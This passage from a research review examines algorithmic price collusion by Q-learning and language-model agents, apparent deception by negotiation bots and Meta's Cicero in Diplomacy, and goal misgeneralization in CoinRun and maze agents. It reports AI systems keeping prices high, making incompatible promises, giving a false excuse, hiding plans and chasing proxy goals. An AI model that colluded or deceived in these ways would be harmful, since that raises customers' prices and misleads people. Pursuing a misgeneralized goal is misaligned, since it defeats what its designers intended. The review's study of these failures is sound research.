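| Always charge low | 3.6 percent |
| Strategies that are not an equilibrium | about 53 percent |

The first two involve reward and punishment, so collusion in the strict sense emerged in more than 40 percent of the pairs. But both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the high pricing came from pairs without a collusive equilibrium. This is evidence against the claim that Q-learning firms "systematically" learn to collude, but it is consistent with the claim that they sometimes do.

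### Poor exploration

High prices may sometimes persist without punishment because the firms' algorithms stopped experimenting before they learned that undercutting is profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) trained algorithms to operate batteries, and the algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause.

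Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had each algorithm update its estimated value for every price after each period, not just for the price it had charged, using what the other prices would have earned. Prices fell to the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, note that these agents ignored the future. Collusion can't be an equilibrium for such agents, so the experiment shows that incomplete learning can cause high prices, but not that it caused those in the 2020 study.

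In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues say that one set of algorithms explored mechanically and the other at random. They maintain that firms exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Exploration can be mechanical if the table starts with very high estimates, because each price then earns less than estimated when the firm first tries it, and the firm moves on to another. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the reply treats high prices that arise this way as spurious. Yet the 2020 paper included a version with high starting estimates and no random exploration, and reported that those firms learned "to collude almost perfectly". If the later classification is right, the profit gain did not distinguish genuine from spurious collusion in the original study.

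Other results suggest that exploration matters. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning firms that explored enough showed no collusion. More possible prices mean more table entries to try out. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that firms taking turns to set prices reached collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, but increasingly fell into price cycles as the number grew. Prices in those cycles were still above the competitive level.

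Den Boer and colleagues also object that the algorithms take too long to start colluding. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds up to less than 0.1 percent of its total discounted profit, so collusion that takes hundreds of thousands of periods to begin would add almost nothing to that total. Calvano and colleagues suggest training the algorithms in simulation first, but that works only if they can still coordinate with a rival they weren't trained against.

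### Testing the punishment directly

The most thorough study so far is by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, stopped all learning, and ran several tests on the fixed policies. Their index of prices is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one firm to cut its price | The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent |
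| Force one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival lowered its price in 960 pairs |
| Pair each agent with a program that keeps its price high until undercut, then charges the competitive price forever | 77 percent of agents undercut it within four periods |
| Pair agents from different training runs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the most profitable plan against the partner's fixed policy | It earned 17.5 percent more, on average, than the learned policy |

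The first row confirms the original finding. The second repeats a result by Epivent and Lambin, who found in the same market that price rises also set off price wars. This doesn't rule out collusion, although it seems odd to punish a rival for moving towards the monopoly price. A rule that enforces a particular price could respond to any departure from it.

The return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92 percent of sessions, and took it to mean that the firms had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained firms with pairs of random tables. The random pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, against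 99 percent for trained firms, and took about 14 periods instead of 5. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but much of it would have happened without training. The further price falls after small cuts aren't conclusive either, since prices set by a lookup table can pass through low values on their way back without any rule of punishment.

The third test is weaker evidence because these agents had never met a program that punishes forever and, with learning off, couldn't find out that this one would. Their failure shows that they don't recognise an unfamiliar punisher, but they might still hold back because of how their own partner responds.

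The last test addresses that possibility and provides the strongest evidence against deterrence. A single price cut doesn't pay, but a longer plan that anticipates the partner's reactions usually does. Both agents were already using the best possible policy against each other in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the firms never try the deviations that would pay. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov similarly found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

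This appears to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' own check, which found that about half of their sessions were in equilibrium along the path of prices actually charged, and that firms lost only 0.2 percent on average by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation let a firm deviate for only one step before returning to its learned policy. If so, both figures can be right. Training may also explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until policies settled, as the original study did, the possible improvement shrank to 10.4 percent, but this estimate comes from only five pairs.

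Q-learning may still be able to produce a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand and showed that they fit in the same table. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which uses a different pricing game, the algorithm settled on charging the competitive price for one period after a price cut. Researchers dispute whether this kind of rule explains the prices in Calvano's market, and the newer evidence favours incomplete learning as the explanation.

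### Familiar rivals

Calvano and colleagues had already tried a version of the test with new partners, which resembles Melting Pot's use of held-out partners. They paired firms from different sessions and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which they took as a sign that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

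With learning switched off, prices do not recover. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from different pairs, even those whose original pairs had settled on the same price failed to coordinate. Each firm had apparently learned how to return to high prices with one particular partner. If a collusive motive were the right explanation, it would have to belong to the pair, since neither firm keeps it when matched with a new rival.

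### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning firms with language models in the same market. In each period the model received its recent sales and profits, both firms' past prices, and notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new plans and set a price. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or indicate that the rival was also a computer program.

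The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two sets of instructions. The first set told the model repeatedly that profit was important, while the second told it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Some prices were above the monopoly level, where joint profit is lower, so maximising joint profit can't fully explain them.

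When Fish and colleagues asked agents given the first set of instructions whether undercutting sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. The extra sentence in the second set therefore changed the agents' behaviour without giving them new information. A preference for high prices that depends this much on a sentence in the instructions is hard to call a stable motive of the model.

The models also wrote out their plans, which Q-learning firms can't do. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars. The agent's prices then rose substantially.

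This intervention shows that the plan's content can change the price, not just correlate with it. Fish and colleagues put "fear" in quotation marks when they describe the result, and this caution is justified because each implanted sentence also contained advice against steep or constant price cuts. An agent that simply followed its notes would behave in the same way. Price wars also came up in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 sentences, although a rarely mentioned concern can still affect prices.

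They analysed past prices and found that agents tended to respond to a rival's low price by charging lower prices themselves for several periods. This is consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment, but so were the first results from the Q-learning firms. Researchers can restart the simulation from any point, so they could force price cuts, price rises and longer deviations on these agents too.

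Fish and colleagues also report high prices with GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, and with firms that use different algorithms, so high prices don't seem to be peculiar to GPT-4. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms chose quantities instead of prices and divided the markets for several products between them without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to study what happens when the agents differ. This matters because competitors in real markets are unlikely to run identical software with identical instructions. In the standard theory, firms must be patient enough to collude, so a difference in patience alone could undermine collusion.

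### Harm and intent

At a price of 1.78, customers pay about 21 percent more than at the competitive price, whether the cause is punishment or incomplete learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with the original study that the high prices are robust. But the remedy depends on the cause. If coordination exists only within a particular pair of algorithms, retraining one firm's algorithm or bringing in a new competitor should disrupt it, though perhaps not for long if the algorithms keep learning.

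How often this happens outside simulations is much less certain. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which 27 percent of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms learn by themselves, but that description covers many methods besides Q-learning.

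Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, and these experiments involve none. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of its market, which they couldn't do with a human manager. Such tests could show whether the software keeps prices high and how it responds when a rival cuts its prices. They wouldn't establish intent, because the software can do both using a table of estimated profits, without representing an agreement or a wish to harm customers.

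Evidence of intent is more likely to come from the people who chose the software. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* distinguishes software that teaches itself to set prices from software that someone coded to collude. It also argues that the Q-learning results depend on competitors adopting the same algorithm, with the same settings, at the same time. Such coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement. Firms may still be responsible for harm they didn't intend. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" for a company that doesn't understand its own pricing technology.

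## Apparent deception in negotiation and Diplomacy

Unlike the Q-learning firms, which could influence each other only through prices, agents that negotiate in words can also mislead each other. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported that Facebook's agents, which divide a few objects with a partner, had learned to do this. Five years later the company, now called Meta, described Cicero, its program for the board game Diplomacy, as "largely honest", while critics called it an expert liar. To judge these claims, we need to know what a program planned when it sent a message and what the message changed.

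### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the negotiation game, two players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for them that add up to 10. The players exchange messages, then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries differ, or the players give up, both score 0.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained their agents in two stages:

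1. **Imitation.** A neural network learns to predict the words of human negotiators, given their values.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** One copy of the network negotiates with another. The first copy's words become more likely after an above-average score and less likely after a below-average one. The second copy doesn't change.

Some agents also planned ahead. Before each message, they generated 10 candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. The table gives average scores, with the agent's score first.

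| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both methods outscored its human partners, but it scored no higher with people than the imitation agent did, because over 40 percent of its negotiations ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues explain that people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. The agent had trained with a partner that gave in more easily.

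### A request for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of agents showing interest in an object worth nothing to them and later giving it up as a concession. They don't report how many. In their example, the values were:

| | Each of 4 books | Each of 2 hats | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. Both proposals were worth 10 points to the agent, but the second was worth 6 to the person instead of 2, so the agent seemed to make a generous concession without giving up any points.

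Asking for the books first could raise the agent's average score. If the agent had asked only for the hats from the start, the person might have held out for one hat, leaving the agent with 5. If half of all people did that and the rest accepted, the agent would average 7.5. If asking for the books first raised acceptance to 80 percent, the average would be 9. These percentages are invented, but training would favour the request for books whenever it raised acceptance. The learning rule uses only the scores that follow each message and has no term for what the person believes.

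The agent may also have learned to open by demanding nearly everything, whatever the objects are worth to it. Researchers could check by changing only the value of the books. An agent with a general habit of demanding a lot would ask for the books at least as often when they were valuable as when they were worthless. Lewis and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The paper describes another misleading habit, which has a simple explanation. Agents often began a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human dialogues, such words usually came near the end, and partners rarely negotiated further. The agents' simulations therefore probably overestimated how often a counter-offer that began with "Deal" would succeed.

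None of the agent's messages in the books example was literally false, but the person objected that the ball would give them nothing, even though it was worth 2 points to them.

### The "secret language"

According to Fortune (2026), the project became famous through headlines announcing that Facebook had shut down robots that invented their own language, and some reports suggested that it did so out of fear. The original paper gives an ordinary technical reason for changing the training method. When both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed. They also added a round of imitation after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

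Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in an interview cited in WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) that the reward depended on how the agents divided the objects, and nothing in it favoured normal English. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so a private code was no use to them. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, Batra also called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change of parameters with shutting down an AI.

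Fortune translates one string of repeated words as an offer to take three objects and leave the rest. That may be right, but confirming it would require checking how the other agent responded.

### Signals without listeners

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows why this check matters. It distinguishes positive signalling, where messages are statistically related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

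They trained pairs of agents on payoff tables that changed at random every round, and let them exchange messages before acting. One measure of signalling was speaker consistency:

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*m*)) ],

summed over the sender's actions *a* and messages *m*. It is zero if the message carries no information about the sender's action. In games with two actions per player it was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves.

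Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the receiver saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although the original messages could no longer affect the receiver. The signals were a by-product of using one network for both actions and messages. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

To test whether the receiver was listening, the researchers changed the message while keeping the game fixed, and calculated how much the receiver's action probabilities changed. The effect was negligible in 89 percent of the two-action games. Deleting messages is a less reliable test, because a network may perform badly on blank input even if the messages were useless. Good scores don't prove communication either, since *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes agents with large networks that memorised their environment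 and solved the task without using the language.

The same method would work for the request for the worthless books. Researchers could replace it with a direct request for the hats and compare how often the partner gives up both hats. With human partners, they would have to randomly assign the two opening requests across many negotiations.

### Defining deception

Deception in the ordinary sense involves a false signal, a false belief that the signal causes, a benefit to the sender, and an intent to mislead. *Deal or No Deal?* provides evidence of only some of these elements.

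| Part | Evidence in the books example |
|---|---|
| False signal | The request suggested an interest in books that the agent's values don't support |
| False belief | The researchers report no measure of what the person thought the agent valued |
| Benefit | The agent scored 10, but there is no comparison with a direct request |
| Intent | There is no test of whether the agent asked for the books because of the effect on the person |

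Some definitions of deception leave out intent. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. Their definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on the study of animal signals and adds that the outcome must benefit the deceiver.

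In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli keep intent in their definition of deception but define intent through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain this definition with a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender can see which. The defender chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an attacker sees that choice before deciding whether to attack.

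The attacker earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender earns 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender earns 2 by defending, while retreating would bring an attack and earn it only 1.

A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if three conditions hold:

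1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The sender doesn't believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. The attacker believes that a weak defender is strong, because it holds back but would attack if it could see that the defender was weak. To test the defender's intent, suppose the attacker never attacked. A weak defender would then earn 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. Since a weak defender defends only when this prevents an attack, it intends to prevent one.

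This definition avoids guesses about inner experience, but the third condition requires less than it seems to. The defender behaves the same whether it is strong or weak, so on this account it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

A similar test of the negotiating agent would be to retrain it with a partner that always gives up the hats and a small penalty for requesting worthless objects. If the agent had asked for books only to influence its partner, it should learn to stop.

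### How Cicero joins plans to words

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. On each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Agreements aren't binding, and a player often needs another's support to advance. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. It combines a language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, with a planning program:

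1. The planner predicts every player's moves from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. It chooses Cicero's own move, and a plausible move for the recipient that would help Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message that fits these two moves, which the researchers call the intent.
4. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or harm Cicero's prospects.
5. The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the latest plan.

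Cicero chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*),

where *u* is the expected value of the action, τ is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose a promised move has a τ of 0.9, and breaking the promise has a τ of 0.01. The second term then favours the promised move by only about 0.0135. If *u* is measured as a share of the final score, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of 1.4 percentage points. The formula has no separate term for keeping one's word.

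Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

### "Largely honest" or an expert liar

Bakhtin and colleagues base their claim that Cicero is honest mainly on its design, which generates messages about the current turn from the move Cicero plans to make. Experts judged 93 percent of 126 unfiltered messages consistent with Cicero's plan. This is good evidence that Cicero's messages were linked to its plans, but it doesn't cover later changes of plan. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans.

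Park and colleagues list "truthful" training data among Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the team made these data by removing the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, and used them to train a model that labels messages with intents. The language model that writes Cicero's messages still learned from the full set of human dialogue.

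Cicero can also conceal its plans. One of its filters predicts how the other players would respond to each possible message and rejects messages that would lower Cicero's expected value, so it can block an honest message that reveals an attack. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception learned by trial and error from deception that targets another's inferences, and mentions Cicero as a system that hides information without an explicit model of its opponents. That description understates the role of the filter, which selects messages by their predicted effect on other players.

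Park and colleagues searched the game transcripts and found several apparent deceptions. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the promise after agreeing with Germany.

The order of the messages counts against a simple change of mind. But Cicero's planner optimises only the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplies the intended moves for later turns. A promise about how France would respond to a future invasion could come from that imitation model, without the planner having chosen it to trick England. The transcript shows incompatible promises, which may be enough to meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception if they form a regular pattern. Calling the deception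 "premeditated", as they do, also requires knowing the intents behind both messages.

In another case, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement was false, but it can't have come from the planner, because intents contain only game moves. The language model had learned from chat between people, for whom such a statement could be true.

### Changed plans and planned lies

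Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, tells England that it will move to Sweden, and then moves elsewhere. Researchers can't tell why from the message and the final move alone. They would also need Cicero's plan when it sent the message and every later revision of that plan.

| Explanation | Plan when sending | Later plan | Final move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere message, changed plan | Sweden | Denmark, after a threat from France | Denmark |
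| Planned lie | Norway | Norway | Norway |
| Language error | Norway | Norway | Norway |

If a player's plan changes after it sends England a message, the original message was sincere, but the player may still mislead England by staying silent about the change. The logs need to include the time of each message, because the player's plan can change between an early promise and a late reassurance.

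A planned lie and a language error leave the same sequence of moves. To tell them apart, researchers could examine the rejected messages and their estimated values, then rerun the same moment many times. If Cicero is lying strategically, its false statements should be more common when they help it, whereas the rate of language errors should not depend on whether they help. Cicero's filter complicates this comparison because it removes errors that would hurt Cicero and lets useful ones through, so the complete system could favour useful falsehoods even if its language model produced them by accident.

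### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often such cases occur. They ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and told the human players they would face an AI. A program translated messages into game moves and counted a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. The human players also marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies.

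| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) |
| People to people | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) |

Cicero broke fewer promises per message than people did, which is evidence against its being an expert liar. But only about half of the cases that the detection program flagged in a checked sample were real, and the program missed 29 percent of the broken commitments. It might also misread people's messages more often than Cicero's. Sending many messages without promises would lower a player's rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues count changing plans without saying so as deception, so their figures don't separate this from a planned lie.

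People nevertheless suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because people identified only five of the 45 lies that other humans admitted telling them. People also lied more to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7 percent for Cicero and 0.6 percent for people, but they divide both counts of lies by all messages that people sent. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3 percent for Cicero and 2.0 percent for people.

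Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of its messages. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over sending random old messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game that included the North Sea promise. These results make that less likely but don't rule it out, since people may respond differently from copies of Cicero. People adopted 10.9 percent of the moves Cicero tried to persuade them to make, while copies adopted 7.0 percent.

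### Newer tests in games

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals in Diplomacy that are likely to be deceptive. It estimates how much the deceiver would gain and how much the victim would lose. This could warn a player before a betrayal, whereas counting broken promises only works afterwards. But a proposal that would make betrayal profitable may still be sincere, so the warning reflects incentives more than intent.

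The 2025 survey *AI Deception* claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Diplomacy gives players a strong incentive to deceive, yet Cicero broke relatively few promises. A lack of capability could explain this, but without an independent measure of capability, any honest system could be dismissed as a counterexample in the same way.

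Other researchers have studied deception in Among Us, a game in which secret impostors try to avoid being exposed by the rest of the group. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* cites a finding that models trained by reinforcement learning are better at deceiving in this game than at detecting deception. The rules require impostors to hide their role, so a good score shows skill at deception but doesn't show that a model tends to deceive when honesty would work as well. The same article describes DeceptionBench, a set of 180 test scenarios with labels for both the models' written reasoning and their answers. Those labels are evidence of intent only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

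## Testing which goal a policy learned in CoinRun

It is hard to tell what goal Cicero was pursuing, because its moves were partly responses to six other players. CoinRun, a simple video game, avoids this difficulty because it has only one player. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, says the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on so many that it can't succeed by memorising one route.

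### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They tested it on new levels with the coin placed randomly within reach. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, unless it happened to bump into the coin on the way.

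The researchers later retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or runs into a monster.

Koch and colleagues chart how often the agent passed the coin but don't give the figures. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right. The other 40.87 percent includes levels where the trained agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin, so the rate at which it passed the coin is lower.

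With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be luck in which ones were chosen. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, an agent that is better at avoiding obstacles would collect more coins by accident. Their clearest evidence is a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent.

### Why training did not settle the goal

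In training, the coin was at the end of the level. The agent's training behaviour therefore can't show whether it is pursuing the coin or just going to the end, and both policies earn the same reward. Which one an agent learns depends on which its network and learning algorithm pick up more easily. Koch and colleagues suggest that running right is the simpler policy, since it mostly repeats one action and doesn't require recognising a coin.

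The researchers also trained agents with the coin at a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels. Agents missed the coin and ran to the end less often as this share increased. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post about the same experiments, a reader interpreted the chart as showing that moving the coin in 2 percent of levels cut this failure to a third.

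Koch and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to pursue the coin, but the same commenter noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often as the share rose. An agent that dies early can't run past the coin, so part of the drop may reflect worse play rather than a better goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provides stronger evidence that varied training helps. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level also coped with coins elsewhere in the level.

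### One policy, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are usually many.

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a three-square corridor. A coin lies on square 3, where the game ends. The agent can move left or right, but moving left from square 1 leaves it in place. The discount factor is 0.9. One possible reward gives 1 for reaching the coin. Another gives 1 for every move right and −1 for every move left. The table shows the value of each move if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards.

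| Move | Reward for the coin | Reward for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Right from square 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Left from square 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Right from square 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left from square 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Moving right is better on both squares under both rewards, so someone who watches the agent walk to the coin can't tell which reward it is maximising. Doubling either reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, and if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal.

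The agent's behaviour still rules out some rewards. If the second reward had no penalty for moving left, the best policy would be to go back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever, and this agent doesn't do that. Its behaviour in a new situation can rule out more. For example, if the agent starts on square 2 and the coin is on square 1, the first reward favours moving left and the second favours moving right.

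Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing agents under different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity if the agents' objective also favours some randomness in their choices. Their method assumes that the same reward explains the behaviour in every setting. This may not hold for a trained network, which could steer towards different things in different settings.

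### Preferences and mistakes

The corridor example also assumes that the agent plays perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy:

π = *p*(*R*)

The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its errors. An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. For the CoinRun agent, at least three pairs fit:

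- It aims for the end of the level and is good at getting there.
- It aims for the coin, but makes the mistake of running past it whenever it isn't at the end.
- It aims to avoid the end of the level, and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.

More test levels can't separate these three pairs, since they all predict the same move in every level. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can be made to fit any policy by defining a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

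They find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The third explanation is the first with the signs of both planner and reward reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Another very short explanation gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does.

They also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be longer than these trivial ones, because people have many specific biases. That part of the argument is informal and may matter less for an agent in a simple game, but the problem of reversed signs remains for both people and agents.

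These results still allow some inferences about goals. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by shared assumptions about what behaviour is reasonable. For CoinRun, we could assume that an agent that can time a jump over a moving monster can also touch a coin beside its path. This assumption is reasonable, though it doesn't come from the recordings, and it makes the second explanation look poor and the third worse.

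The results also don't prevent prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows exactly what the agent will do in every state. The observer still can't work out what would count as helping the agent, which might mean taking it to the wall, to the coin, or away from both. Their theorem also covers only behaviour, not evidence from inside the network, which could show, for example, whether the network registers a coin in the middle of a level at all.

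### Pulling cues apart

"It goes to the end" could also mean either that the agent is heading for the wall or that it is just moving right. Koch and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

Their network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy but doesn't choose actions. In a typical test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the network as a whole may not have had a single goal.

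Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze game. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently chose the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game. These agents had learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel of the image. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference, so the first result doesn't show that such agents generally favour colour over shape.

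In another experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which appeared in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys had been a means to a reward in training, and the agent kept doing it when the extra keys were useless.

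### Editing the network

Reading a network's activity without changing it can give a misleading picture of its goal. Earlier research on ordinary CoinRun levels suggested that an agent's value estimate rose in response to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, this response mostly disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier research, said that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed.

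Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, went further and edited an agent's network. The agent came from the same research as the CoinRun one and had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

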